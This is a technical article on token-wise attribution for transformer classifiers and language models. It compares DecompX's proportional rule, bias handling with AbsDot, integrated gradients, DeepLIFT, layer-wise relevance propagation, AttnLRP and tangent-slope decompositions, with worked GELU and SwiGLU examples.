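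The researchers' implementation for BERT, *modeling bert* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, adds $10^{-12}$ to the pre-activation before dividing, to prevent division by zero. If inputs of 2 and −2 cancel exactly, the code gives both tokens a share of zero. The slope just next to that point is 0.5, which would give shares of 1 and −1. Both pairs of shares add up to the correct output of zero, so a correct total is weak evidence that the shares are right. Exact cancellation is rare with real numbers.

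The rule also requires each neuron to have a single pre-activation, so applying DecompX to a model with SwiGLU neurons means also deciding how to divide the product of gate and value.

### Two ways of handling biases

The formulas so far leave out the model's bias parameters, which add the same numbers regardless of the input text. A BERT layer has biases in its attention block, in both matrices of its MLP and in both normalisations, where they appear as $\beta$.

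In attention, the biases that belong to the value vectors look as if they depend on the tokens, because the head multiplies them by attention weights. They don't, because those weights sum to one:

$$\sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_O^h b_V^h = \sum_h W_O^h b_V^h.$$

Here $b_V^h$ is head $h$'s value bias and $W_O^h$ is its output matrix. DecompX can therefore combine this term with the output bias into one constant vector.

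One option is to leave the biases out of the tokens' parts. The biases still influence the standard deviations and the slopes, because the forward pass uses them. Suppose the neuron in the running example has a bias of 1, in addition to the 2 from A and −1 from B. Its pre-activation is then 2, its output is 1.954 and its slope is 0.977. The tokens' shares are 1.954 and −0.977, and the remaining 0.977 belongs to the bias. To recover the model's actual vector, one has to add the biases' share to the sum of the tokens' parts.

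The other option is to spread each bias over the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues do this with weights that they call AbsDot, short for the absolute value of a dot product. If $b$ is the bias and $r_k$ is token $k$'s part at the point where the model adds it, then

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot r_k|}{\sum_m |b \cdot r_m|}, \qquad r_k \;\leftarrow\; r_k + \omega_k b.$$

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so they divide the whole bias among the tokens. If DecompX divides every bias in the model this way, the tokens' parts alone add up to the actual vectors and class scores.

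AbsDot assumes that a bias most affects the parts that are long and closely aligned with it. It uses dot products, which increase with both length and alignment. Cosine similarity measures only alignment, so a part of almost no length, such as one from a padding token, could receive a large share of the bias.

For example, let $b = (1, 0)$, and let the parts of A and B be $(3, 4)$ and $(-1, 5)$. The dot products are 3 and −1, so A gets three quarters of the bias and B gets one quarter. Their new parts are $(3.75, 4)$ and $(-0.75, 5)$. B gets some of the bias even though its part pointed away from it, because the formula ignores the sign of the dot product. Signed weights would be worse because they can become very large. If the dot products were 3 and −2.9, they would add up to only 0.1, and the tokens would receive 30 and −29 times the bias.

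In the MLP, this choice changes the shares directly, because DecompX spreads the first bias before applying the slopes. With the same weights of three quarters and one quarter, the shares for the neuron with a bias of 1 would be 2.687 for A and −0.733 for B. If the bias is not spread, they are 1.954 and −0.977. The neuron's output is the same in both cases.

AbsDot also makes a token's contribution depend on how finely the text is divided. Suppose that token A is split into two word pieces, whose parts have dot products of 5 and −2 with the bias. These still add up to 3, but their weights are now $5/8$ and $2/8$, so the word's share of the bias rises from 75% to 87.5%. This doesn't happen when the biases are kept out of the parts, because a word's contribution is then always the sum of its pieces' contributions.

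No token causes a bias, so any way of dividing it among tokens is a convention. DecompX's configuration file, *decompx utils* on Hugging Face, uses AbsDot by default but also allows equal shares, shares by length or cosine similarity, or giving the whole bias to the classification token that BERT places at the start of every text. Another option adds a "bias token" with its own contribution vector, which passes through the later layers like any other. This last option seems the most transparent for someone who wants complete totals, because it shows how much of the score came from the biases rather than from any word.

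The code differs from the paper in two details. In the paper, the AbsDot weights for the attention bias come from the attention term alone, whereas the Hugging Face implementation calculates them after adding the residual connection. That connection usually adds a long vector from the token's own position, so the change can shift much of the bias towards that token. In the first layer, the code also leaves the value bias inside each position's value vector, where the attention weights divide it among the tokens. Anyone comparing DecompX scores from two implementations would need to check these choices first.

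### From the last layer to class scores

After the last layer, each position holds a vector made of $N$ parts, one for each input token. BERT classifies a text using only the vector at the classification token's position, where attention has already brought information from the other tokens. DecompX can therefore discard the parts at all other positions.

This vector first passes through the pooler, a small layer with a tanh activation:

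$$p = \tanh(q), \qquad q = W_P\, x_{\mathrm{cls}} + b_P.$$

DecompX divides the pooler's output with the proportional rule, using a slope of $\tanh(q)/q$ for each unit. Tanh passes through the origin and always increases, so it meets both assumptions. A final linear layer then produces a logit for each class:

$$y_c = w_c \cdot p + b_c.$$

Collecting the pooler's slopes in a vector $\varphi$, the contribution of token $k$ to the logit of class $c$ is

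$$y_{c \leftarrow k} = w_c \cdot \big(\varphi \odot W_P\, x_{\mathrm{cls} \leftarrow k}\big).$$

DecompX either leaves out $b_P$ and $b_c$ or spreads them by AbsDot, as in the layers below. If it spreads them, the tokens' contributions add up exactly to the logit.

As an example, suppose a sentiment classifier has a pooler with two units and no biases. The first unit receives 1.5 from token A and −0.5 from token B, so its pre-activation is 1 and its output is 0.762. The slope is also 0.762, and the shares are 1.142 and −0.381. The second unit receives 0.2 from A and 1.8 from B. Its output is 0.964, its slope is 0.482, and the shares are 0.096 and 0.868. The output weights are $(2, 1)$ for "positive" and $(-1, 0.5)$ for "negative".

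| | Token A | Token B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.38 | 0.11 | 2.49 |
| Negative | −1.09 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Positive minus negative | 3.48 | −0.71 | 2.77 |

The classifier predicts "positive" because of token A. Token B also raises the "positive" logit, but it raises the "negative" logit by more. The predicted probability depends on the difference between the two logits, so B works against the prediction. A user who looked only at the "positive" logit would miss this, but can easily check it by subtracting B's signed share of the "negative" logit from its signed share of the "positive" logit.

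Other tasks need a different last step. To find the answer to a question in a passage, for instance, BERT scores each position once as the start of the answer and once as the end. A linear layer produces these scores directly, so the last step is just a dot product between each position's contribution vectors and the layer's weights.

### Why vector lengths are no longer needed

DecompX applies the model's own classifier to each contribution vector, rather than reducing the vector to its length as GlobEnc does. The classifier's output weights turn each vector into one number per class, in the same units as the logit.

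The length of a word's contribution vector can't show whether the word supports or opposes a label, and it includes components in directions that don't affect the logit. A word's share of the logit avoids both problems.

Because DecompX uses the classifier, each of its scores refers to a particular output. A token gets one score for its contribution to "positive" and another for its contribution to "negative", rather than a single overall importance. A model that hasn't been given a task, such as BERT straight after pre-training, has no class score to divide, so a researcher who wants one number for each token must go back to lengths or distances.

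The same idea works wherever a model ends in a dot product. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, applied DecompX to dense retrievers, which turn a query and a document into one vector each and use the dot product of the two as a relevance score. If $q_j$ is the part of the query vector from token $j$, and $d_k$ is the part of the document vector from token $k$, then

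$$q \cdot d = \sum_j \sum_k q_j \cdot d_k.$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of tokens, so the researchers could draw the score as a grid with the query's words on one side and the document's on the other. In an early look at 60 retrieval failures, the grids suggested that the models relied on exact matches between names and gave little weight to the word that answered the question. For example, one retriever failed to match "Esteban" with the variant spelling "Estevao".

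Fayyaz and colleagues also checked the patterns in these grids with controlled experiments. They wrote pairs of documents that differed in only one respect, such as the presence of the answer or the position of the key sentence, and compared the scores over 250 queries. The models preferred literal matches and early positions, as the grids had suggested. This is encouraging evidence that DecompX's signed contributions can be useful, though it doesn't test the exact size of any of them.

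### The cost of keeping the parts separate

An ordinary forward pass stores one vector at each of $N$ positions, while DecompX stores $N$ vectors at each position, or $N^2$ in all. The table shows the memory this takes for a 512-token text in BERT-base, whose vectors have $d = 768$ entries, at four bytes per number.

| Vectors in one layer | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | $N d$ | 1.6 MB |
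| Contribution vectors | $N^2 d$ | 0.8 GB |
| Contributions to the MLP's 3,072 neurons | $4 N^2 d$ | 3.2 GB |
| Contributions through attention, with the 12 heads separate | $12 N^2 d$ | 9.7 GB |

The last row reflects the order of calculations in the code on Hugging Face, which first applies each head's output matrix, expanding 64 numbers to 768, then weights the results by attention and adds up the heads. Applying the attention weights before the output matrix would give the same answer and keep this step at about 0.8 GB. The $N^2 d$ numbers for the contribution vectors are harder to avoid.

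Computing time also grows. The model's matrices must act on $N$ vectors at each position, which takes about $N$ times as much computation as the forward pass. In attention, computing each token's contribution to each position requires a sum over all positions, so the computation in that step grows with the cube of the text's length.

If the biases stay out of the parts, each token's part depends only on the fixed values from the forward pass, so a user can save memory by processing a few tokens at a time. The user can also follow whole sentences instead of tokens by adding together the parts of each sentence's tokens at the start. Both shortcuts are less simple with AbsDot, which needs every token's dot product to calculate the weights.

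Without such savings, memory use rises quickly in larger models. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model whose vectors have 8,192 entries, one layer's contribution vectors would take up about 275 GB, even at two bytes per number. A model in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions would need about half of that, because later tokens contribute nothing to earlier positions. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate even GPT-2 or T5, and tested DecompX only on encoders for English text classification.

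## The same shares from integrated gradients and from a backward pass

Modarressi and colleagues present the straight line in DecompX as a workaround, which they chose for completeness and efficiency. The same line follows from integrated gradients, a general attribution method, and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation also needs far less computation to produce the shares.

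### The average slope of an activation function

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, explains the difference between a function's output at the actual input $x$ and its output at a baseline input $b$. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the function's slope with respect to each variable along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the variable has moved:

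$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

These amounts always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

In their 2023 analysis of feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues apply integrated gradients only at the activation function, since the rest of the layer already splits by token without it. They treat a neuron as a function with one input $z_k$ per token, which applies $g$ to the sum $z$ of those inputs. Their baseline sets every input to zero. Since GELU(0) = 0, the tokens' shares add up to the neuron's output.

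The integral has a simple solution in this case. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, each token's input is $\alpha z_k$ and the pre-activation is $\alpha z$. The slope is then $g'(\alpha z)$ for every token, because each input enters the sum in the same way. Token $k$'s share is therefore

$$z_k\int_0^1 g'(\alpha z)\,d\alpha \;=\; z_k\,\frac{g(z)-g(0)}{z} \;=\; z_k\,\frac{g(z)}{z}.$$

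This is DecompX's proportional rule. The slope $\theta = g(z)/z$ is the average slope of the activation function between zero and the actual pre-activation. For the GELU neuron that receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B, the slope rises from 0.5 at zero to 1.083 at the pre-activation of 1 and averages 0.841, the slope DecompX uses.

The derivation only requires the activation function to pass through the origin and be smooth enough that its slope can be integrated. The function doesn't have to be monotonic, so GELU's dip below zero doesn't affect the equality.

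### An "exact" method and a "coarse" one

Kobayashi and colleagues say that DecompX uses a "coarse linear approximation" and that their own decomposition involves no approximation. This contrast is mistaken for the activation function, because the two formulas give every token the same share of every neuron. They left the effect of DecompX's approximation on their analysis to future work, but at this step the approximation has no effect apart from the treatment of biases.

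Any numerical error comes from integrated gradients, because Kobayashi and colleagues approximate the integral by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which takes a weighted average of the slope at a few chosen points. With two points, the average slope in the example would be 0.8408 instead of 0.8413. More points would reduce the error, but dividing $g(z)$ by $z$ avoids it and takes a single operation. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their analysis would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters, and some of that computation goes into the unnecessary integral.

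The remaining difference is how the bias is handled. Kobayashi and colleagues treat everything that reaches the neuron from bias parameters as one more input to the sum, and they keep its share in a separate bias part. The tokens' shares then match DecompX's when DecompX leaves the biases out of the tokens' parts (1.954 for A and −0.977 for B in the earlier neuron with a bias of 1), but not when it spreads the biases by AbsDot. Kobayashi and colleagues also stop at the end of one layer and take the vectors' lengths to measure how MLPs change the attention map.

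One can also treat the bias as part of the function and not as an input. That is in effect what DeepLIFT does when its reference input is zero. DeepLIFT is a backward attribution method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017. It compares the network's values with those it has on a reference input, and its rescale rule multiplies each input's difference from the reference by

$$\frac{g(z) - g(z_0)}{z - z_0},$$

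where $z_0$ is the neuron's pre-activation on the reference input. If $z_0$ is zero, the multiplier is $\theta$ and the rule is the same as DecompX's. But a neuron with a bias of 1 has a pre-activation of 1 even when no token contributes anything. The multiplier is then $1.954 - 0.841 = 1.113$, so A gets 2.226 and B gets −1.113. Together they account for the change from the reference, and the other 0.841 is what the neuron would output from its bias alone.

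Both divisions are complete. DecompX's line starts at the origin, with no token contributions and no bias, while DeepLIFT's starts with the bias already included. DeepLIFT's division therefore seems closer to measuring what the text added. The difference matters for BERT and GPT-2, but not for Llama models, whose MLPs have no biases.

### From the logit back to the tokens

With the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the slopes $\theta$ frozen, the whole model is linear apart from the biases, so the logit for class $c$ has the form

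$$y_c = \sum_k m_{c,k}\cdot x^0_k + \beta_c.$$

Here $x^0_k$ is the embedding of token $k$, the vector $m_{c,k}$ combines all the routes by which that embedding can affect the logit, and $\beta_c$ is the total contribution from the biases.

DecompX calculates $m_{c,k}\cdot x^0_k$ from the input side. It starts with the embedding and applies one matrix after another until it reaches the output weights $w$. One can also start with the output weights and apply the same matrices in reverse order. For a single route through matrices $M_1$ to $M_L$,

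$$w^\top\big(M_L\cdots(M_1x)\big) = \big((w^\top M_L)\cdots M_1\big)x.$$

The two sides differ only in where the brackets are, so they are equal. The vector in front of $x$ on the right is the gradient of the logit with respect to the embedding in the frozen model. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients during training, finds this vector for every token in one pass and sums over the routes. Each token's share is the dot product of its gradient with its embedding.

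Suppose the logit is 3 times the example neuron's output. In the forward pass, A's share of the logit is $3 \times 1.683 = 5.05$ and B's is $3 \times (-0.841) = -2.52$. In the backward pass, the gradient is 3 at the neuron's output and $3 \times 0.841 = 2.52$ at its pre-activation. Multiplying the pre-activation gradient by the inputs of 2 and −1 again gives 5.05 and −2.52. The ordinary gradient would use the slope at the pre-activation, 1.083, and give 6.50 and −3.25, which add up to 3.25 rather than the logit of 2.52.

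Arras and colleagues prove this kind of equivalence for each type of layer. In their implementation, the activation function becomes

$$\hat g(z) = z\cdot\left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{const}},$$

where the software treats the bracket as a constant. The output is still $g(z)$, but the gradient is now $\theta$. The researchers change normalisation and attention in the same way and leave the linear layers as they are. This takes a few lines of code in a standard library.

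For GELU, the bracket is $\Phi(z)$. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) computes it directly, which avoids dividing by zero. When the inputs cancel exactly ($z = 0$), this version still uses a slope of 0.5, whereas Arras and colleagues suggest setting the output to a constant zero, which gives every token a contribution of zero.

The equivalence covers only the shares without biases. AbsDot's weights depend on the tokens' parts inside the network, which a backward pass doesn't calculate, so using AbsDot requires carrying the vectors forwards.

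### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015, originally for image classifiers. It starts by calling the logit the relevance of the output. Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied. If input $i$ has the value $h_i$ and reaches unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is the unit's total, the rule is

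$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

An activation function has only one input, so all of its relevance passes to that input unchanged. This is the identity rule.

Together, these two steps give the proportional rule. A neuron passes all of its relevance $R$ to its pre-activation, and a token that supplied $z_k$ of the total $z$ receives $R\,z_k/z$. If the logit is the neuron's output, $R$ is $g(z)$ and the token's share is $g(z)\,z_k/z$. This argument uses no straight line and does not approximate the activation function.

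The biases are part of the totals $z_j$, so they absorb some of the relevance. Arras and colleagues point out that the tokens' relevances add up to the logit only if all the biases are zero. They recommend checking an implementation by setting the biases to zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that divide the output by different rules. One rule counts only the inputs that push a unit upwards. For the example neuron, it would give all 0.841 to A and nothing to B. Arras and colleagues note that such rules have worked better for image models, while the simple proportional rule works well for text.

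Jafari and colleagues tested the frozen coefficients on a related task, predicting the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt. They used 100 pairs of prompts about who gives an object to whom, with the two names swapped within each pair. For the outputs of MLPs in GPT-2 Large, predictions from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for the frozen coefficients. This suggests that the coefficients capture something about the model's behaviour beyond adding up correctly. But they tested components rather than tokens, and they froze the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation slopes all at once, so the result doesn't show how much the slopes contributed.

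### Which direction to choose

The backward pass takes much less compute than DecompX when a user wants the tokens' shares of only one or two logits. For a two-class sentiment classifier, it requires one ordinary forward pass and two backward passes, whereas DecompX does the work of roughly one forward pass per token. If only the difference between the two logits matters, a single backward pass from that difference is enough.

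Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, estimate that memory use can grow with only the square root of the number of layers if the software recomputes some activations instead of storing them. This requires one additional forward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, used a backward method on Llama 3.1 8B to trace which neurons and tokens were responsible for the answers to 10,000 arithmetic prompts. The tracing took about six hours on four GPUs, even though the neurons required more than one backward pass per prompt.

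A backward pass also gives the relevance of every hidden unit it goes through. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find neurons behind a prediction in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic", and one of the relevant neurons responded to text about cold temperatures. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another that responded to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. Contribution vectors show which tokens a hidden vector came from, but not how much each hidden unit mattered to the prediction.

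The forward calculation is better when there are many outputs to explain. After one run, the user can divide any class score, any word's logit or any hidden vector among the tokens. A backward pass divides only one number, so dividing a hidden vector in BERT-base would take 768 passes. One backward pass through the query encoder would also not be enough for the grids that Fayyaz and colleagues drew for dense retrievers, because it would give each query word's total contribution to the relevance score but not its contribution in combination with each word of the document.

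### How AttnLRP treats attention

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues developed for transformers, also uses the identity rule for activation functions, so it treats an ordinary GELU MLP the same way as DecompX without biases. It also treats the scale in normalisation layers as fixed. Achtibat and colleagues explain that doubling a vector's length hardly changes its normalised version, so the ordinary gradient multiplied by the input is almost zero, and nearly all the relevance would end up in a leftover term. Expanding the function around zero avoids this and leads to the fixed scale.

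The departure is in attention. When a model multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, frozen attention gives all the relevance of the product to the value. AttnLRP gives half to the value and half to the weight, and then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. If $e_i$ is the score that enters the softmax, $\alpha_i$ is the resulting weight and $R_i$ is that weight's relevance, the score receives

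$$e_i\Big(R_i - \alpha_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.6 on position A and 0.4 on position B, and that their value vectors would add 3 and 1 to the logit at full weight. The head then adds 2.2, of which frozen attention attributes 1.8 to A's value and 0.4 to B's. AttnLRP splits each amount equally between value and weight, so the values get 0.9 and 0.2, and so do the weights. If the weights come from attention scores of 0.405 and 0, the first score receives $0.405 \times (0.9 - 0.6 \times 1.1) = 0.10$ and the second receives nothing. The other 1.00 of the weights' relevance doesn't reach any token.

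Achtibat and colleagues assign that remainder to a hidden bias in the softmax. They argue that a softmax produces equal weights even when all its scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't depend on the scores. This is reasonable, but the tokens' shares then generally don't add up to the logit. In return, tokens can get credit for directing attention, which they never get when attention is frozen. No method that carries contribution vectors with fixed attention weights would reproduce AttnLRP's numbers.

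The evidence is mixed on which method is better. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) in order of relevance, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the gap in the model's confidence between the two cases. On next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and relevance propagation with frozen attention scored 7.85. Arras and colleagues tested how highly each method ranked the subject of a sentence when the model chose between a singular and a plural verb. A score of 1 means that the subject always ranked first.

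| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families. One possible factor is that the MLPs in Llama models also multiply two quantities, and the two methods have different rules for products.

### Gated MLPs

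In a SwiGLU MLP, each neuron's output is $\sigma(u)\,v$, where the gate $u$ and the value $v$ are both sums over tokens. Freezing the slope $\sigma(u)/u$ makes the activation function linear in $u$, but the output is still a product of $u$ and $v$. If the backward pass then sends the full gradient to both factors, it counts the output twice.

Suppose a neuron's gate receives 2 from token A and nothing from token B, and its value receives 1 from B and nothing from A. The output is $\sigma(2) \times 1 = 1.762$. Both tokens are necessary, since the output would be zero if either were missing. The simplest way to avoid counting the output twice is to freeze the whole gate, as frozen attention does with attention weights. This assigns all 1.762 to B and none to A, even though A's contribution opened the gate.

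The alternative is to give each factor half of the output, or 0.881 per token. Achtibat and colleagues derive this equal split from Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order of adding the factors. The first factor added has no effect and the second produces the whole output, so each gets half on average.

Integrated gradients gives a third answer. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to the actual input, the gate is $2\alpha$ and the value is $\alpha$. B's share is the average of $\sigma(2\alpha)$ over the path, which is 0.78, and A gets the remaining 0.98. B's share is smaller because $\sigma$ curves upwards between 0 and 2, so it lies below the straight line from the origin to its value at 2. If $\sigma$ followed that line, the shares would be equal.

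All three rules are versions of one formula. If tokens supply $u_k$ of the gate and $v_k$ of the value, token $k$'s share is

$$\sigma(u)\,v\left(\lambda\,\frac{u_k}{u} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{v_k}{v}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the output that goes to the gate.

| Rule | $\lambda$ | Token A (gate) | Token B (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gate | 0 | 0 | 1.762 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
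| Integrated gradients | 0.557 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The shares are complete for any $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ makes no difference if every token supplies the same fraction of the gate as of the value, and it matters most when the gate and the value come from different tokens, as they do here.

For integrated gradients,

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma(u)}\int_0^1\sigma(\alpha u)\,d\alpha.$$

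Kobayashi and colleagues say that their decomposition also covers SwiGLU. Integrated gradients can handle two sums, but the formula in their paper is for one, and the shortcut $g(z)/z$ no longer gives the answer. The extra work would be modest. The integral depends only on $u$, so one could tabulate its values in advance. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every token, one could also freeze it and still obtain all the shares in a single backward pass.

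For large positive gates, $\lambda$ approaches one half and integrated gradients approaches the equal split. For negative gates, the two methods can even give shares of opposite sign. If A had supplied −5 to the gate instead of 2, the output would be −0.033. The equal split would give each token −0.017, but integrated gradients would give A 0.123 and B −0.156. The path passes through the dip in $\sigma$ before the gate closes, so B gets a negative share for the dip and A gets a positive share for bringing the output back towards zero. These shares are small, but they are several times the neuron's output, and a large model has many neurons.

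Recent relevance methods split a product's relevance equally between its two factors. AttnLRP does this for all products, and Jafari and colleagues do it for the gates in Gemma 2 and in Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues apply the same rules to Llama 3.1 8B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, where the shares at each layer add up to the logit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also halves the gradients through gated MLPs.

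Arora and colleagues found that completeness isn't always informative. When they divided the activations of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B among the input tokens, most of the total in later layers went to the beginning-of-text token. They suspect this happens because some attention heads attend to that token by default, and they leave the token out of their attributions.

The half rule avoids "spurious doubling", as Jafari and colleagues say in justifying it, but any other value of $\lambda$ would too. Their method and that of Arora and colleagues both freeze the attention weights, so a token gets no credit for drawing attention to another token's value. Yet in the MLP, where the gate multiplies a value much as an attention weight does, a token that opens the gate for another token's value gets half of the output.

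## Tangent slopes with an unassigned remainder

DecompX draws a straight line from the origin to the neuron's point on the activation curve. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses the tangent at that point instead. The tangent usually misses the origin, and its intercept goes to a separate bias part rather than to any token. The paper appeared at the same conference as DecompX, in July 2023, but its method is designed for models that predict the next word.

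### The tangent at the actual pre-activation

For a neuron with pre-activation $z$, the output is

$$g(z) = g'(z)\,z + r, \qquad r = g(z) - g'(z)\,z,$$

where $g'(z)$ is the slope of the activation function at $z$, and $r$ is the intercept, the height of the tangent at zero. A token that supplied $z_k$ of the pre-activation gets $g'(z)\,z_k$. This is the tangent rule.

GELU's slope is $\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The neuron in the running example receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B, so its pre-activation is 1 and its slope is 1.083. Multiplying each contribution by the slope gives A a share of 2.167 and B a share of −1.083, which add up to 1.083. The neuron's output is 0.841, so the difference of −0.242 goes to the bias part, even though this neuron has no bias parameter.

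The proportional rule uses a slope of $\Phi(z)$, which differs from the tangent slope by $z\,\varphi(z)$. The gap is widest at pre-activations of 1 and −1 and is almost zero when $|z|$ exceeds about 4. GELU's intercept, $-z^2\varphi(z)$, lies between −0.294 and 0, so one neuron's remainder is small. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and their remainders all have the same sign before the second matrix combines them.

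The rules can also disagree about the direction of a token's contribution. Suppose the neuron receives 1 from A and −2 from B. Its pre-activation is −1, where the tangent slope is −0.083 and the proportional slope is 0.159.

| Inputs from A and B | Rule | Token A | Token B | Unassigned | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | Tangent | 2.167 | −1.083 | −0.242 | 0.841 |
| 2 and −1 | Proportional | 1.683 | −0.841 | 0 | 0.841 |
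| 1 and −2 | Tangent | −0.083 | 0.167 | −0.242 | −0.159 |
| 1 and −2 | Proportional | 0.159 | −0.317 | 0 | −0.159 |

With the second pair of inputs, the tangent rule flips the sign of every token's share, because GELU slopes downwards at pre-activations below about −0.75. This is correct for small changes. For example, raising A's input from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from −0.159 to −0.166. But neither rule gets both signs right when a whole input is removed. Without A the output would be −0.045, so A lowered it, as the tangent rule implies. Without B the output would be 0.841, so B also lowered it, as the proportional rule implies.

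The two rules coincide for ReLU. Each half of its curve lies on a line through the origin, with slope 1 above zero and slope 0 below it, so the tangent is the line DecompX uses and the intercept is zero. The only exception is a pre-activation of exactly zero, where ReLU has no tangent and the software has to set a slope.

### Carrying the bias part through the layers

Oh and Schuler keep one contribution vector per token at each position, plus one bias vector. They freeze the attention weights and the standard deviations, as DecompX does. Let $u_{i \leftarrow k}$ be token $k$'s part of the normalised vector that enters the MLP at position $i$, let $u^b_i$ be the bias part of that vector, and let $z_i$ now stand for the pre-activations of all the neurons there. The MLP's output then has the parts

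$$v_{i \leftarrow k} = W_2\big(g'(z_i) \odot W_1 u_{i \leftarrow k}\big),$$

$$v^b_i = W_2\big(g'(z_i) \odot (W_1 u^b_i + b_1) + r_i\big) + b_2,$$

where $r_i$ collects the neurons' intercepts. The bias part also takes in the biases from attention and normalisation.

The bias part passes through the later layers like any other part. If the neuron in the running example writes the vector $c$, a neuron in the next layer that reads the direction of $c$ receives 2.167 from A, −1.083 from B and −0.242 from the bias part, ignoring normalisation and what was already in the residual stream. By the last layer, the bias part contains both the model's bias parameters and the intercepts from every MLP, and the two can't be separated using the final vector alone.

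The remainder can be much larger in a gated MLP. Oh and Schuler define the rule for an activation function with one input, but it extends naturally to a product. Each token gets the slope with respect to the gate times its gate input, plus the slope with respect to the value times its value input. In the earlier SwiGLU example, A supplies 2 to the gate, B supplies 1 to the value, and the output is 1.762. The tangent rule gives A 2.18 and B 1.76. This counts the output roughly twice, so the remainder is −2.18, which is larger in magnitude than the output.

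### What "exact" means

Oh and Schuler call their decomposition exact if the activation function is "differentiable almost everywhere", as GELU and ReLU both are. On their conference poster, they describe the hidden states as decomposed "exactly" and the activation function as "approximated using tangent slopes". Both descriptions are correct because the tangent, like DecompX's line, meets the curve at the actual pre-activation.

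In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) confirmed this numerically by applying the tangent rule to translation models that use swish, a smooth activation function with non-zero intercepts. The parts added up to the full vectors to within about one part in 100,000. They needed 64-bit arithmetic to reach that precision.

However, the sum would be exact with any slope. If we gave the example neuron a slope of 5, A would get 10, B would get −5, and a remainder of −4.159 would restore the total. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) acknowledge this for a related method for image models in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They call whatever the gradient misses an "implicit bias" and note that this makes the total correct by definition.

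Oh gave a stricter condition in the abstract of a talk at Ohio State University, Clippers' *Byung-Doh Oh on decomposing autoregressive LM hidden states*. There, the decomposition is exact if the activation function is piecewise linear, which is true of ReLU but not GELU. This is a stronger sense of "exact", because the tangent to a piecewise linear function matches the function over a range of pre-activations. The intercept is constant within that range, so small changes in the tokens don't change it. The paper's condition guarantees only the sum, so the talk's condition is more informative for anyone who wants to read the intercepts as a fixed property of the model.

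Srinivas and Fleuret give a good argument for having a remainder. They prove that, for piecewise linear functions in general, a set of scores, one per input, cannot both account for the whole output and depend only on the linear formula that applies around the actual input. A linear formula with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, which is one number too many for $D$ scores. They conclude that an explanation should report the bias terms separately.

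The drawback appears when a function has levelled off. One of their examples is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input gets none of the output and the bias terms get all of it, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

### A bias part that depends on the tokens

In the running example, the remainder of −0.242 exists only because of A and B. With neither token, the pre-activation would be zero, and so would the remainder. The name "bias part" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a term that doesn't depend on the text. Mickus and Vázquez make the related point in a footnote that the approximation "obfuscates token-level attribution" because the slopes belong to one particular mixture of tokens.

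Even with ReLU, a token can change the bias part without receiving any attribution for the change. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of 1 and receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B. The output is 2, of which 1 belongs to the bias part. If B supplies −4 instead, the neuron switches off and the bias part falls to zero.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, noticed this problem and reassigned the tokens' effect to the tokens. They set the bias part's share to what the neuron would output from the bias part alone, which is 1 in both cases above, and divide the rest among the tokens. When B supplies −4, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the tokens' shares must sum to −1. Dividing this in proportion to their signed inputs gives A 1 and B −2, the same shares as DeepLIFT with a reference input of zero. Where the inputs nearly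 cancel, Yang and colleagues use absolute values instead, as AbsDot does for biases.

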